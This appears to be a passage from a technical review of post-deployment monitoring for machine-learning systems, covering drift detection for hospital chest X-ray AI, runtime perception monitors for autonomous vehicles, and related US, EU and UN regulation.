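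Another response is to look only for harmful drift. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors. They use labelled data to find a threshold that separates likely large errors from small ones, then count how often new cases exceed it. The second model only has to rank most of the larger errors above the smaller ones, not predict their size accurately. In their tests, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error size, but the threshold still identified 40% to 90% of the large errors.

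These tests used tables of data, such as house prices and health surveys. The method controls false alarms only if small errors that look like large ones do not become more common. A new scanner could break this condition by making every image differ from the second model's training data, including images that the first model still classifies correctly.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A threshold of 0.05 means that a single test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs an independent test every week will have at least one false alarm in a year with a probability of

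1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

A hospital that tests for drift weekly at a 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year. Dividing the threshold by 52 would reduce the probability of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but each test would then need much stronger evidence or more images. Kore and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the number of alarms in their study can't be used to predict how many a hospital would get from continuous use.

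Amoukou and colleagues instead use a sequential test based on a confidence sequence, a range that is recalculated after every new case. The range contains the true value at all times with, for example, 95% probability, so the hospital can check the result as often as it likes. The method raises an alarm when the lower end of the range for the share of large errors exceeds the original share by more than an agreed tolerance.

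The test uses the average since monitoring began, so it detects late changes more slowly. Suppose 10% of cases have large errors for 300 days, the share then jumps to 20%, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The average takes another 75 days to exceed 12%, even without any statistical uncertainty. Restarting the test regularly would shorten this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

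*WATCH* (2025) presents sequential tests that can adapt to shifts developers expect and raise an alarm for others. A separate test monitors only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, the method attributes the alarm to concept shift, which could be caused by, for example, a new microbial strain that is unusually severe in children. A hospital still needs to know patients' actual outcomes to detect concept shift.

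### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should use tests with stated error rates in place of occasional manual checks. They propose to keep two questions separate. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it collects labels and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which it sets in advance according to what would matter clinically:

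no action: M_before − M_after ≤ τ
action: M_before − M_after > τ

M can be accuracy, sensitivity or another measure. Some tolerance is necessary because measured performance always fluctuates. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period.

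The second test can require many labels. If 5% of patients have the disease, 400 labelled images contain only 20 cases, and a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative images, but they list the shortage of labels as an open problem, along with finding the groups of patients for whom a model has become worse.

They also consider rival approaches. Continual learning updates the model as new data arrive, but it needs frequent labels and makes it hard to tell which version made a given decision. Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that a change has just occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. They criticise conformal methods, the family to which *WATCH* belongs, for assuming that the order of cases carries no information, which is often untrue in hospitals.

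This last criticism also applies to their own tests, which make the even stronger assumption that the cases within each period are independent and come from one distribution. Ten X-rays of the same patient in one week would violate both assumptions. Dolin and colleagues also object that conformal methods cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from concept shift, but *WATCH* describes a way to do so.

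Dolin and colleagues also disagree with Kore and colleagues about explanations. Dolin and colleagues list the MMD's ability to highlight which features differ as an advantage. Kore and colleagues, who used the MMD on real X-rays, write that no trustworthy automatic method yet exists for finding the cause of a drift. The two views are compatible if the features are numbers from an autoencoder, because a radiologist who knows that the 212th number has changed still doesn't know whether to look at the scanner or the patients.

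### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital can try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores instead of testing for drift. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Since most networks are overconfident, developers first have to correct the scores with labelled images from the original setting.

A simple version chooses a confidence threshold t so that, on the labelled images,

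share of images with confidence above t = accuracy

If the model was right on 85% of these images and 85% of them have a confidence above 0.7, then the threshold t is 0.7. If only 78% of the images from a new scanner have a confidence above 0.7, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 78%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) refines this with a separate correction for each class. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can give the right overall accuracy but the wrong accuracy for a rare cancer. The paper's tool, MOVAL, also averages several kinds of confidence score.

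They tested MOVAL on classification and on the segmentation of organs and lesions in scans. The table shows the average difference between the estimated and true values, in percentage points:

| Quantity | Classification | Segmentation of 2D slices | Segmentation of 3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| F1 score | 14.8 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
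| Precision | 24.1 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| AUROC | 8.1 | not tested | not tested |

In classification, MOVAL estimated accuracy well but not sensitivity. With an average error, a model that MOVAL estimated to have 85% sensitivity could have a true sensitivity of about 69%. The results for medical images alone may be better or worse, because two of the three classification tasks used small everyday photographs. The third used skin images from seven collections the model had not seen. Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of scores for different tasks, and a hospital without labels could not check which combination suits its images.

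The method assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness holds for the new images. Li and colleagues found that it often does when only the scanner or the site changes. They advise against relying on it after a change in the patient population or in how doctors define a diagnosis, and they state that no method can guarantee the estimate under arbitrary shift. If a new scanner makes a model more confident but less accurate, the estimate will rise while the true accuracy falls. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample whenever a shift is severe.

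### CUSUM charts

A batch test can miss a small change that persists, because no single batch looks unusual enough. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. After each image t, the running total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The hospital investigates when C crosses a limit. The weight w depends on what the chart is meant to detect. Suppose that p is the expected probability of a positive result for a patient, given their age and sex, and that the hospital wants to know if the odds of a positive result have doubled. The weight is then

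w = ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a positive result, and w = −ln(1 + p) after a negative one

With p = 0.2, each positive result adds 0.51 and each negative one subtracts 0.18. As long as 20% of results are positive, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the odds double, a third of results are positive and the total rises by about 0.05 per image, so the total crosses a limit of 4 after roughly 80 images. A second chart can detect halved odds in the same way.

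Because p differs between patients, an influx of older people with more disease doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. But the adjustment covers only the characteristics in the formula, so a rise in pneumonia among patients of the same age and sex would look like a change in the model.

### FAMOS in two British hospital groups

Luis and colleagues combined several kinds of monitoring in their 2026 test of FAMOS on two commercial chest X-ray tools. The system processed 898 X-rays at one hospital group and 564 at another, without sending images outside the hospitals. Results appeared on a central display after an average of 20 seconds.

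The researchers reduced each image to 27 numbers and calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how far an image lies from the average relative to the normal spread. Of the 898 images, 78 exceeded the threshold. Positioning errors by staff were the most common problem. Other images stood out because they showed implants or medical devices, and repeating the scan would not change that.

The 78 images do not show how common poor images are, because the researchers derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the same collection. A little under 10% of the images were almost certain to exceed it, and 78 of 898 is 8.7%. The check also did not test for change over time. If every image had come from a badly adjusted scanner, the average would have reflected that scanner and the images would not have stood out.

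The researchers monitored the tools' outputs with two CUSUM charts for every finding, adjusted for age and sex, one to detect a doubling of the odds and one to detect a halving. The first tool began to report one finding too often and two others too rarely, and the second reported one too often. The other charts stayed within their limits.

Each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the two tools had reported 40 findings between them, the resulting 80 charts would have produced four false alarms on average even without drift. The four signals may therefore be due to chance. The study included no known fault, so it also cannot show how reliably FAMOS would detect one.

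FAMOS also tracked how often people agreed with the AI tools. At each hospital group, four readers judged 180 X-rays each in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% in the first group, while the fitted trend rose from about 71% to 83% in the second. No individual reader's chart crossed its control limit. Growing agreement could mean that readers had stopped checking carefully, or that they had learned when the tool was right. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it lacked correct diagnoses for the X-rays.

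The image and output results come from only one hospital group because the other group's data expired after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. A hospital that deletes monitoring data this quickly could not use them to investigate a cancer that appears two years later. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform, so an independent test with deliberately introduced faults would be valuable.

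### One detector for each hospital

A central monitor that pools results from many hospitals has more data, but it can miss a fault at one hospital. If one of four equally large hospitals installs a faulty scanner, only a quarter of the pooled images change.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues simulated drift in four groups of patients by inserting random changes into the outputs of a model that predicts from MRI scans how breast cancer will respond to treatment. A pooled detector detected 55% of the changed batches, compared with 86% for separate detectors that each had a local reference. But the separate detectors raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 86%, compared with 93% for the pooled detector.

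The evidence is limited because two of the local reference sets contained only 11 and 14 patients, and the changes were simulated with artificial numbers rather than produced by a real scanner. For a new hospital with no reference images, the researchers start with a shared reference and gradually mix in local results as long as the detector finds no drift. This method did better than the pooled detector, but a slow change that never triggers an alarm could become part of the reference.

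### What US and EU rules require

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring models in use. Dolin and colleagues also cite the FDA's guidance on medical software, which emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in practice. Such guidance is not binding. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to monitor certain devices after sale, but it does not require hospitals to run drift detectors.

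The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires manufacturers to operate a post-market surveillance system for every device but does not prescribe a drift test. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and adds monitoring duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, but these do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can meet such duties only if it learns how its product performs in each hospital, so it depends on hospitals to share data.

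Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some companies may have plans they did not disclose.

### What hospitals do

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored AI had no continuous drift detection, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

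In interviews with radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not yet monitoring AI, largely because many of their projects were at an early stage. A common way to check a model was to compare its results with radiologists' reports by hand, which is simple and provides labels but takes staff time.

Large centres can do more. The Mayo Clinic has introduced 17 of its own imaging algorithms since 2019. Cook, Klug and colleagues report in *State of the AI* (2026) that the clinic has recently put more effort into monitoring them. According to Luis and colleagues, its monitoring programme includes daily, weekly and annual checks of use, failures, drift and feedback from staff.

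If an AI system clears normal X-rays without a radiologist, there are no radiologists' reports to compare its results with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared images, because staff report too few adverse events for a hospital to rely on those reports. The sample would have to be large. If the system wrongly clears one X-ray in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

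## Per-image monitors in vehicles

A hospital can wait weeks for a drift detector to collect a batch of images, but collecting a batch takes too long in a moving car. At 10 frames a second, a batch of 500 images takes 50 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. Even a warning two seconds before the car reaches a stationary obstacle leaves only 60 metres to brake. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 64 metres to stop the car, so it would still hit the obstacle at about 28 km/h.

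Vehicles therefore need runtime monitors, which check for each image whether the vision system's output can be trusted. The table compares five kinds of monitor and shows how each performs in two difficult cases.

| Monitor | Signal | Confident error in a familiar-looking scene | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's own score | Escapes | Escapes if the wrong answer gets a high score |
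| Out-of-distribution score | Distance from the training images | Escapes | Can escape, because a patch may change little of the image |
| Disagreement | Differences between models or sensors | Escapes if they all make the same error | Escapes if the patch fools every model |
| Check over successive frames | Sudden changes in tracked objects | Escapes if the error is there from the start | Escapes if the patch works from the start |
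| Camera-blockage detector | Dirt, water or glare in the image | Escapes | Escapes unless the patch resembles dirt |

### Confidence thresholds

The model's confidence is the signal that needs the least extra computation, since the detector already calculates it. But if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, it outputs no box for that pedestrian, so there is no low score to trigger an alarm.

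*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* includes an experiment on what it costs to limit such misses. The researchers left a standard detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and looked for the highest threshold at which it would miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. To allow for the limited number n of labelled images, they required that

n/(n + 1) × average miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2

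With 99 images, for example, the average miss rate on those images must be no higher than 19.2%.

With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, so many that a car could not drive if it braked for all of them. Separate thresholds produced far fewer false detections, 1.6 to 6.2 per image, on DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With a single threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog.

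Separate thresholds also require the car to know which condition it is in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog. They now propose to fix the price of a miss instead. Let λ be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object, and p the calibrated probability that a box contains a real object. Dropping the box has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should keep it if

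p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

Setting λ = 9 keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. This makes the trade-off explicit but cannot recover an object for which the detector proposes no box.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an image lies from the training images, whatever the driving model's confidence. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, turned each camera image into a list of features f with a large pretrained network such as DINOv2. Their simplest score compares f with the average f̄ of the training images:

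score = f·f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

A score near 1 means the new features point in almost the same direction as the average. More complex versions estimate how dense the training images are in each region of the feature space and flag images that fall in sparse regions. When the researchers removed flagged images, segmentation of the remaining ones improved.

Earlier monitors used reconstruction error. Developers train an autoencoder on ordinary driving, which then reproduces unfamiliar scenes less accurately. *DeepGuard* (2021) sets the alarm threshold from the errors in normal driving. For a false-alarm rate of 2%, the threshold is the error that 98% of normal images stay below. For *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), researchers added rain, snow and changes of daylight to a driving simulator. Their tool, SelfOracle, had a false-alarm rate of 1% under normal conditions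 in that simulator. Either rate holds only while normal driving stays the same, because harmless images from a new city may also have larger errors.

Light fog is hard to detect with such scores. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) gives results for one density-based score at three levels of fog. FPR95 is the error rate on either the foggy or the clear images when the threshold keeps the error rate on the other group at 5%. The visibility figures use the standard conversion from fog density.

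| Approximate visibility | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.605 | 92.3% |
| 300 m | 0.703 | 84.6% |
| 150 m | 0.882 | 47.8% |

Under Keser and colleagues' definition, the first row would mean that a monitor that rejects 5% of clear images accepts 92.3% of the foggy ones. Accepting them may do little harm if the driving model still works at 600 metres' visibility. The experiment did not cover the far denser fog in which most cars failed ADAC's test.

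An unfamiliar image also does not necessarily make the system fail. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this with VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. By this definition, VAD failed on 31.4% of 5,119 frames from the nuScenes dataset.

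| Information the monitor used | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the front-camera image | 0.500 |
| Unfamiliarity of VAD's internal map of the surroundings | 0.526 |
| VAD's internal planning features | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, driving command and planned path | 0.900 |
| The last two combined | 0.890 |

The first two monitors measured only unfamiliarity and did little better than chance. The researchers trained the other three on examples of failure. The best of these did not use VAD's internal features, which matters for monitoring a commercial system from outside. When this monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest fell to 17.1%.

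The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so they may have contained little that was unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity scores did better in a second task, drawing lane maps, with AUROCs of up to 0.729. The 0.900 also overstates how well the best monitor recognises danger, because a path can differ from the human driver's and still be safe. The same kind of monitor scored only 0.703 at detecting plans that would have passed within a metre of another road user.

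An engineer can't tell from a score alone what is wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore proposes a monitor made of readable rules that describe the conditions in which perception is untrustworthy. These rules are easier to check, but they only cover conditions similar to those in the data used to create them.

### Disagreement between models and sensors

If several models give different answers for the same image, at least one must be wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measured the spread of predictions among a group of models. The spread was largest when dense fog coincided with a low sun. In a stop-sign test at 30 mph, the models recognised the sign dangerously late, but their predictions varied widely at that point, so a monitor could have used the spread as a warning.

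Models trained on similar data can share a blind spot. If they all overlooked a pedestrian in reflective clothing, for example, their agreement would look reassuring. Disagreement also predicted collisions poorly in Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. One of the paper's comparison methods, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. For the planner UniAD, the method's AUROC for predicting collisions was 0.64 on real driving data and 0.50 in a simulator.

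Sensors of different types are less likely to fail together than sensors of the same type. A printed patch that hides a van from a camera detector doesn't change the distance a lidar measures to it. But fog disturbs lidar too, so a mismatch between the camera and the lidar doesn't show which one is right. And if a parked van hides a child from both sensors, both will indicate that the road is clear.

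### Checks over successive frames

A real car does not vanish from one frame to the next, so a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time, can flag a sudden disappearance as suspicious. *AdROD* (2026) uses this to save computing power. One version, AdROD-II, switches on its defence against patches only when a tracked object abruptly disappears, and needs about 3% more computation than the undefended detector.

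At 20 to 30 km/h, cars with this defence almost never failed to stop. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II missed more stops if the system processed only 5 to 10 frames a second, because the tracker had less time to confirm an object was there before it disappeared. The defence may also never start if the patch already works when the object first comes into view. Certified masking does not depend on earlier frames, but it needs many predictions for each image.

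Another approach is to ignore any change that lasts for only a frame or two, but this may not help against patches. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that failures caused by a patch lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average in three driving systems built on multimodal models, and concluded that filtering over time is ineffective.

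That conclusion depends on the length of the filter. At 10 frames a second, eight frames last 0.8 seconds, so a tracker that kept an object for a full second after losing sight of it would bridge the average failure. But it would also keep false detections for a second, and the car might brake for something that was never there.

### Blocked, dirty and dazzled cameras

A dedicated detector can look for dirt or water on the lens. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each one is soiled. The location matters because dirt covering the sky is less dangerous than dirt covering the road ahead. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) shows a system that detected a bus through a water drop but marked the road badly. Switching off every function at the first drop would have discarded the correct detection of the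 bus.

*SoilingNet* lists more useful responses: the car can start a cleaning system, lower the confidence of the affected outputs, or switch some of them off. Cleaning is the only response to an alarm that can remove the cause.

Fog and low sun need a separate check because they can blind a camera even when its lens is clean. NHTSA makes a similar distinction in its inquiry into Tesla's late or missing alerts, where it defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some glare. A blockage detector can't help if the view is clear but the model misinterprets it.

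### How many collisions a monitor can predict

Xiong and colleagues count false alarms per minute of driving instead of per image, which makes their figures some of the most informative recent ones. Their monitor, RiskMonitor-G, uses a planner's internal features and the predicted paths of other road users to estimate whether the planned path will cause a collision within three seconds. They tested it with four planners on about 50 minutes of recorded driving from nuScenes. No car crashed in these recordings, so they defined a collision episode as a period in which the planner's path would have crossed the actual position of another road user.

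The monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes, depending on the planner, when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. An alarm counted as a detection if it came between three seconds before an episode and the episode's end, so some of these warnings may have left no time to brake.

The researchers also connected the monitor to UniAD's brakes in a simulator. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, including results for a simple rule that brakes when the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path:

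| Situation | No monitor | Simple rule | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The simple rule produced about three quarters of the improvement. All the simulated scenes were dangerous, so the test did not penalise unnecessary braking. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for real roads.

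The monitor also depends partly on the planner's perception. On the real recordings, the planners had not detected the object in 11% to 21% of the collisions. A version of the monitor without the predicted paths detected a smaller share of these collisions than of the others at the same false-alarm rate.

A monitor can avoid some of this dependence by examining the camera image itself. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the planned path onto the image and asked a multimodal model whether the path was safe. They tested this on 15,321 simulated frames with walls, suddenly braking cars and pedestrians on the road. A frame counted as unsafe if following the path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds.

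On its own, the model Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe frames. The researchers then trained a small classifier on its internal features and used labelled examples to set thresholds intended to catch 90% of unsafe frames. The resulting monitor flagged 89.6% of them, but also 51.8% of the safe frames. Only about a quarter of its alarms were correct, even though one frame in six was unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary driving.

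Neither experiment isolated the effect of fog, darkness or glare. The separate experiment with night thresholds isolated darkness, but it counted missed objects in single images, so it could not measure how early a warning would come.

### What a low false-alarm rate means at ten frames a second

At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 images an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would produce 36 false alarms an hour. If a real hazard occurred once in 100 hours of driving, there would be 3,600 false alarms for each real hazard.

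The obvious remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 28 hours and three in a row about once in 28,000 hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a puddle or a strange shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another. Suppose that each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing in the next frame. The 36 false alarms then form about seven runs an hour, with an average length of five frames:

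| Alarms required in a row | False interventions per hour, independent | False interventions per hour, 80% continue | Minimum added delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 7.2 | None | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.036 | 5.8 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.6 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.0 | 0.9 s | 27 m |

With realistic images, waiting may therefore help far less than a calculation that assumes independent frames suggests. The delay can also exceed the minimum in the table. Even if frames are independent, a monitor that recognises a hazard in 90% of them needs 3.7 frames on average to produce three alarms in a row. At 50%, it needs an average of 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

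The acceptable delay depends on the hazard. Fog usually lasts for minutes, so waiting one second to confirm it adds little risk if the car has already slowed down. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may leave a car about 0.3 seconds to react, as in the earlier example at 40 km/h, and waiting for three consecutive frames would take up 0.2 seconds of that. A developer could use a long confirmation period for visibility alarms and a short one for objects in the car's path.

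### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is often the best first response, because a false alarm then costs only a little time. A safe speed v satisfies

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ visible distance

where t is the system's reaction time and a is its deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car that can detect obstacles 60 metres away can drive at up to 72 km/h. If fog cuts this distance to 20 metres, the limit falls to 39 km/h. The calculation works only if the monitor estimates the distance correctly, and a car that slows down sharply on a foggy motorway may be hit from behind.

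Handing control to the driver takes longer. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with study averages ranging from under one second to almost 20. People took longer when they held a phone or another device, and responded faster in urgent situations. Many of the studies used driving simulators, where participants know they are safe. The time to the first response also understates the time a driver needs, because drivers may grab the wheel before they understand the situation.

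The average driver in those studies would use almost all of a three-second warning before starting to act. Monitors such as RiskMonitor-G are therefore better suited to automatic braking than to handovers. LKAlert, the system in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025), uses dashboard video and vehicle data to try to predict failures of commercial lane-keeping systems one to three seconds ahead. That may be enough warning for a driver who is already watching the road, but not for one who is reading.

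*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) aimed to provide earlier warnings by training a model to predict whether the driving system would fail at any point in a coming period, instead of only at the present moment. Fog, dusk and dirt on the lens often develop gradually, so early warning is more feasible for them than for a pedestrian who suddenly appears.

The monitor's delay adds to the driver's. If the monitor took one second to recognise poor visibility and another half-second to issue an alert, and the driver then took 2.7 seconds to respond, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 126 metres in that time.

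A car without a driver has to bring itself to a safe state. Braking to a stop from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres. Stopping in a live lane creates a new danger, so the car should reach the hard shoulder or an exit if it can still see well enough. If the alarm comes only after the camera is blinded, the car may be unable to get there.

### What standards and UN rules require

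Two voluntary standards address these problems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a working camera system missing a pedestrian in fog. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and keep watching for new triggering conditions after the vehicle is on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to weaknesses specific to machine learning, including differences between training data and real use. Neither standard prescribes a particular monitor or a maximum miss rate.

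Binding international rules for self-driving vehicles are coming. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, they do not cover driver-assistance systems, so they exclude systems that require constant supervision, such as Tesla's FSD.

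The manufacturer has to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, explains that the manufacturer must also present a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified and reduced the hazards. If the domain excludes dense fog, the safety case will hardly be convincing unless the car can recognise such fog and respond safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal for the global text that specifies a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared for certain cases.

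Manufacturers must continue to track and report how their vehicles perform on the road after sale, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley adds that under the draft, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to update their list of hazards. This post-sale monitoring could reveal that a runtime monitor, which has to act within a fraction of a second, keeps missing the same kind of fog.

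Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. The May proposal specifies images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event. These images could show investigators what the camera captured before a crash, though they might begin too late to show when visibility became poor.

The rules have two legal forms. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the new Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

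Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM wrote in June that they would do so in about a month, while a UN official told AFP, in the report carried by The Korea Herald, that he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement better, because the agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. The working group also planned to use its session of 14 to 18 September 2026 to submit guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
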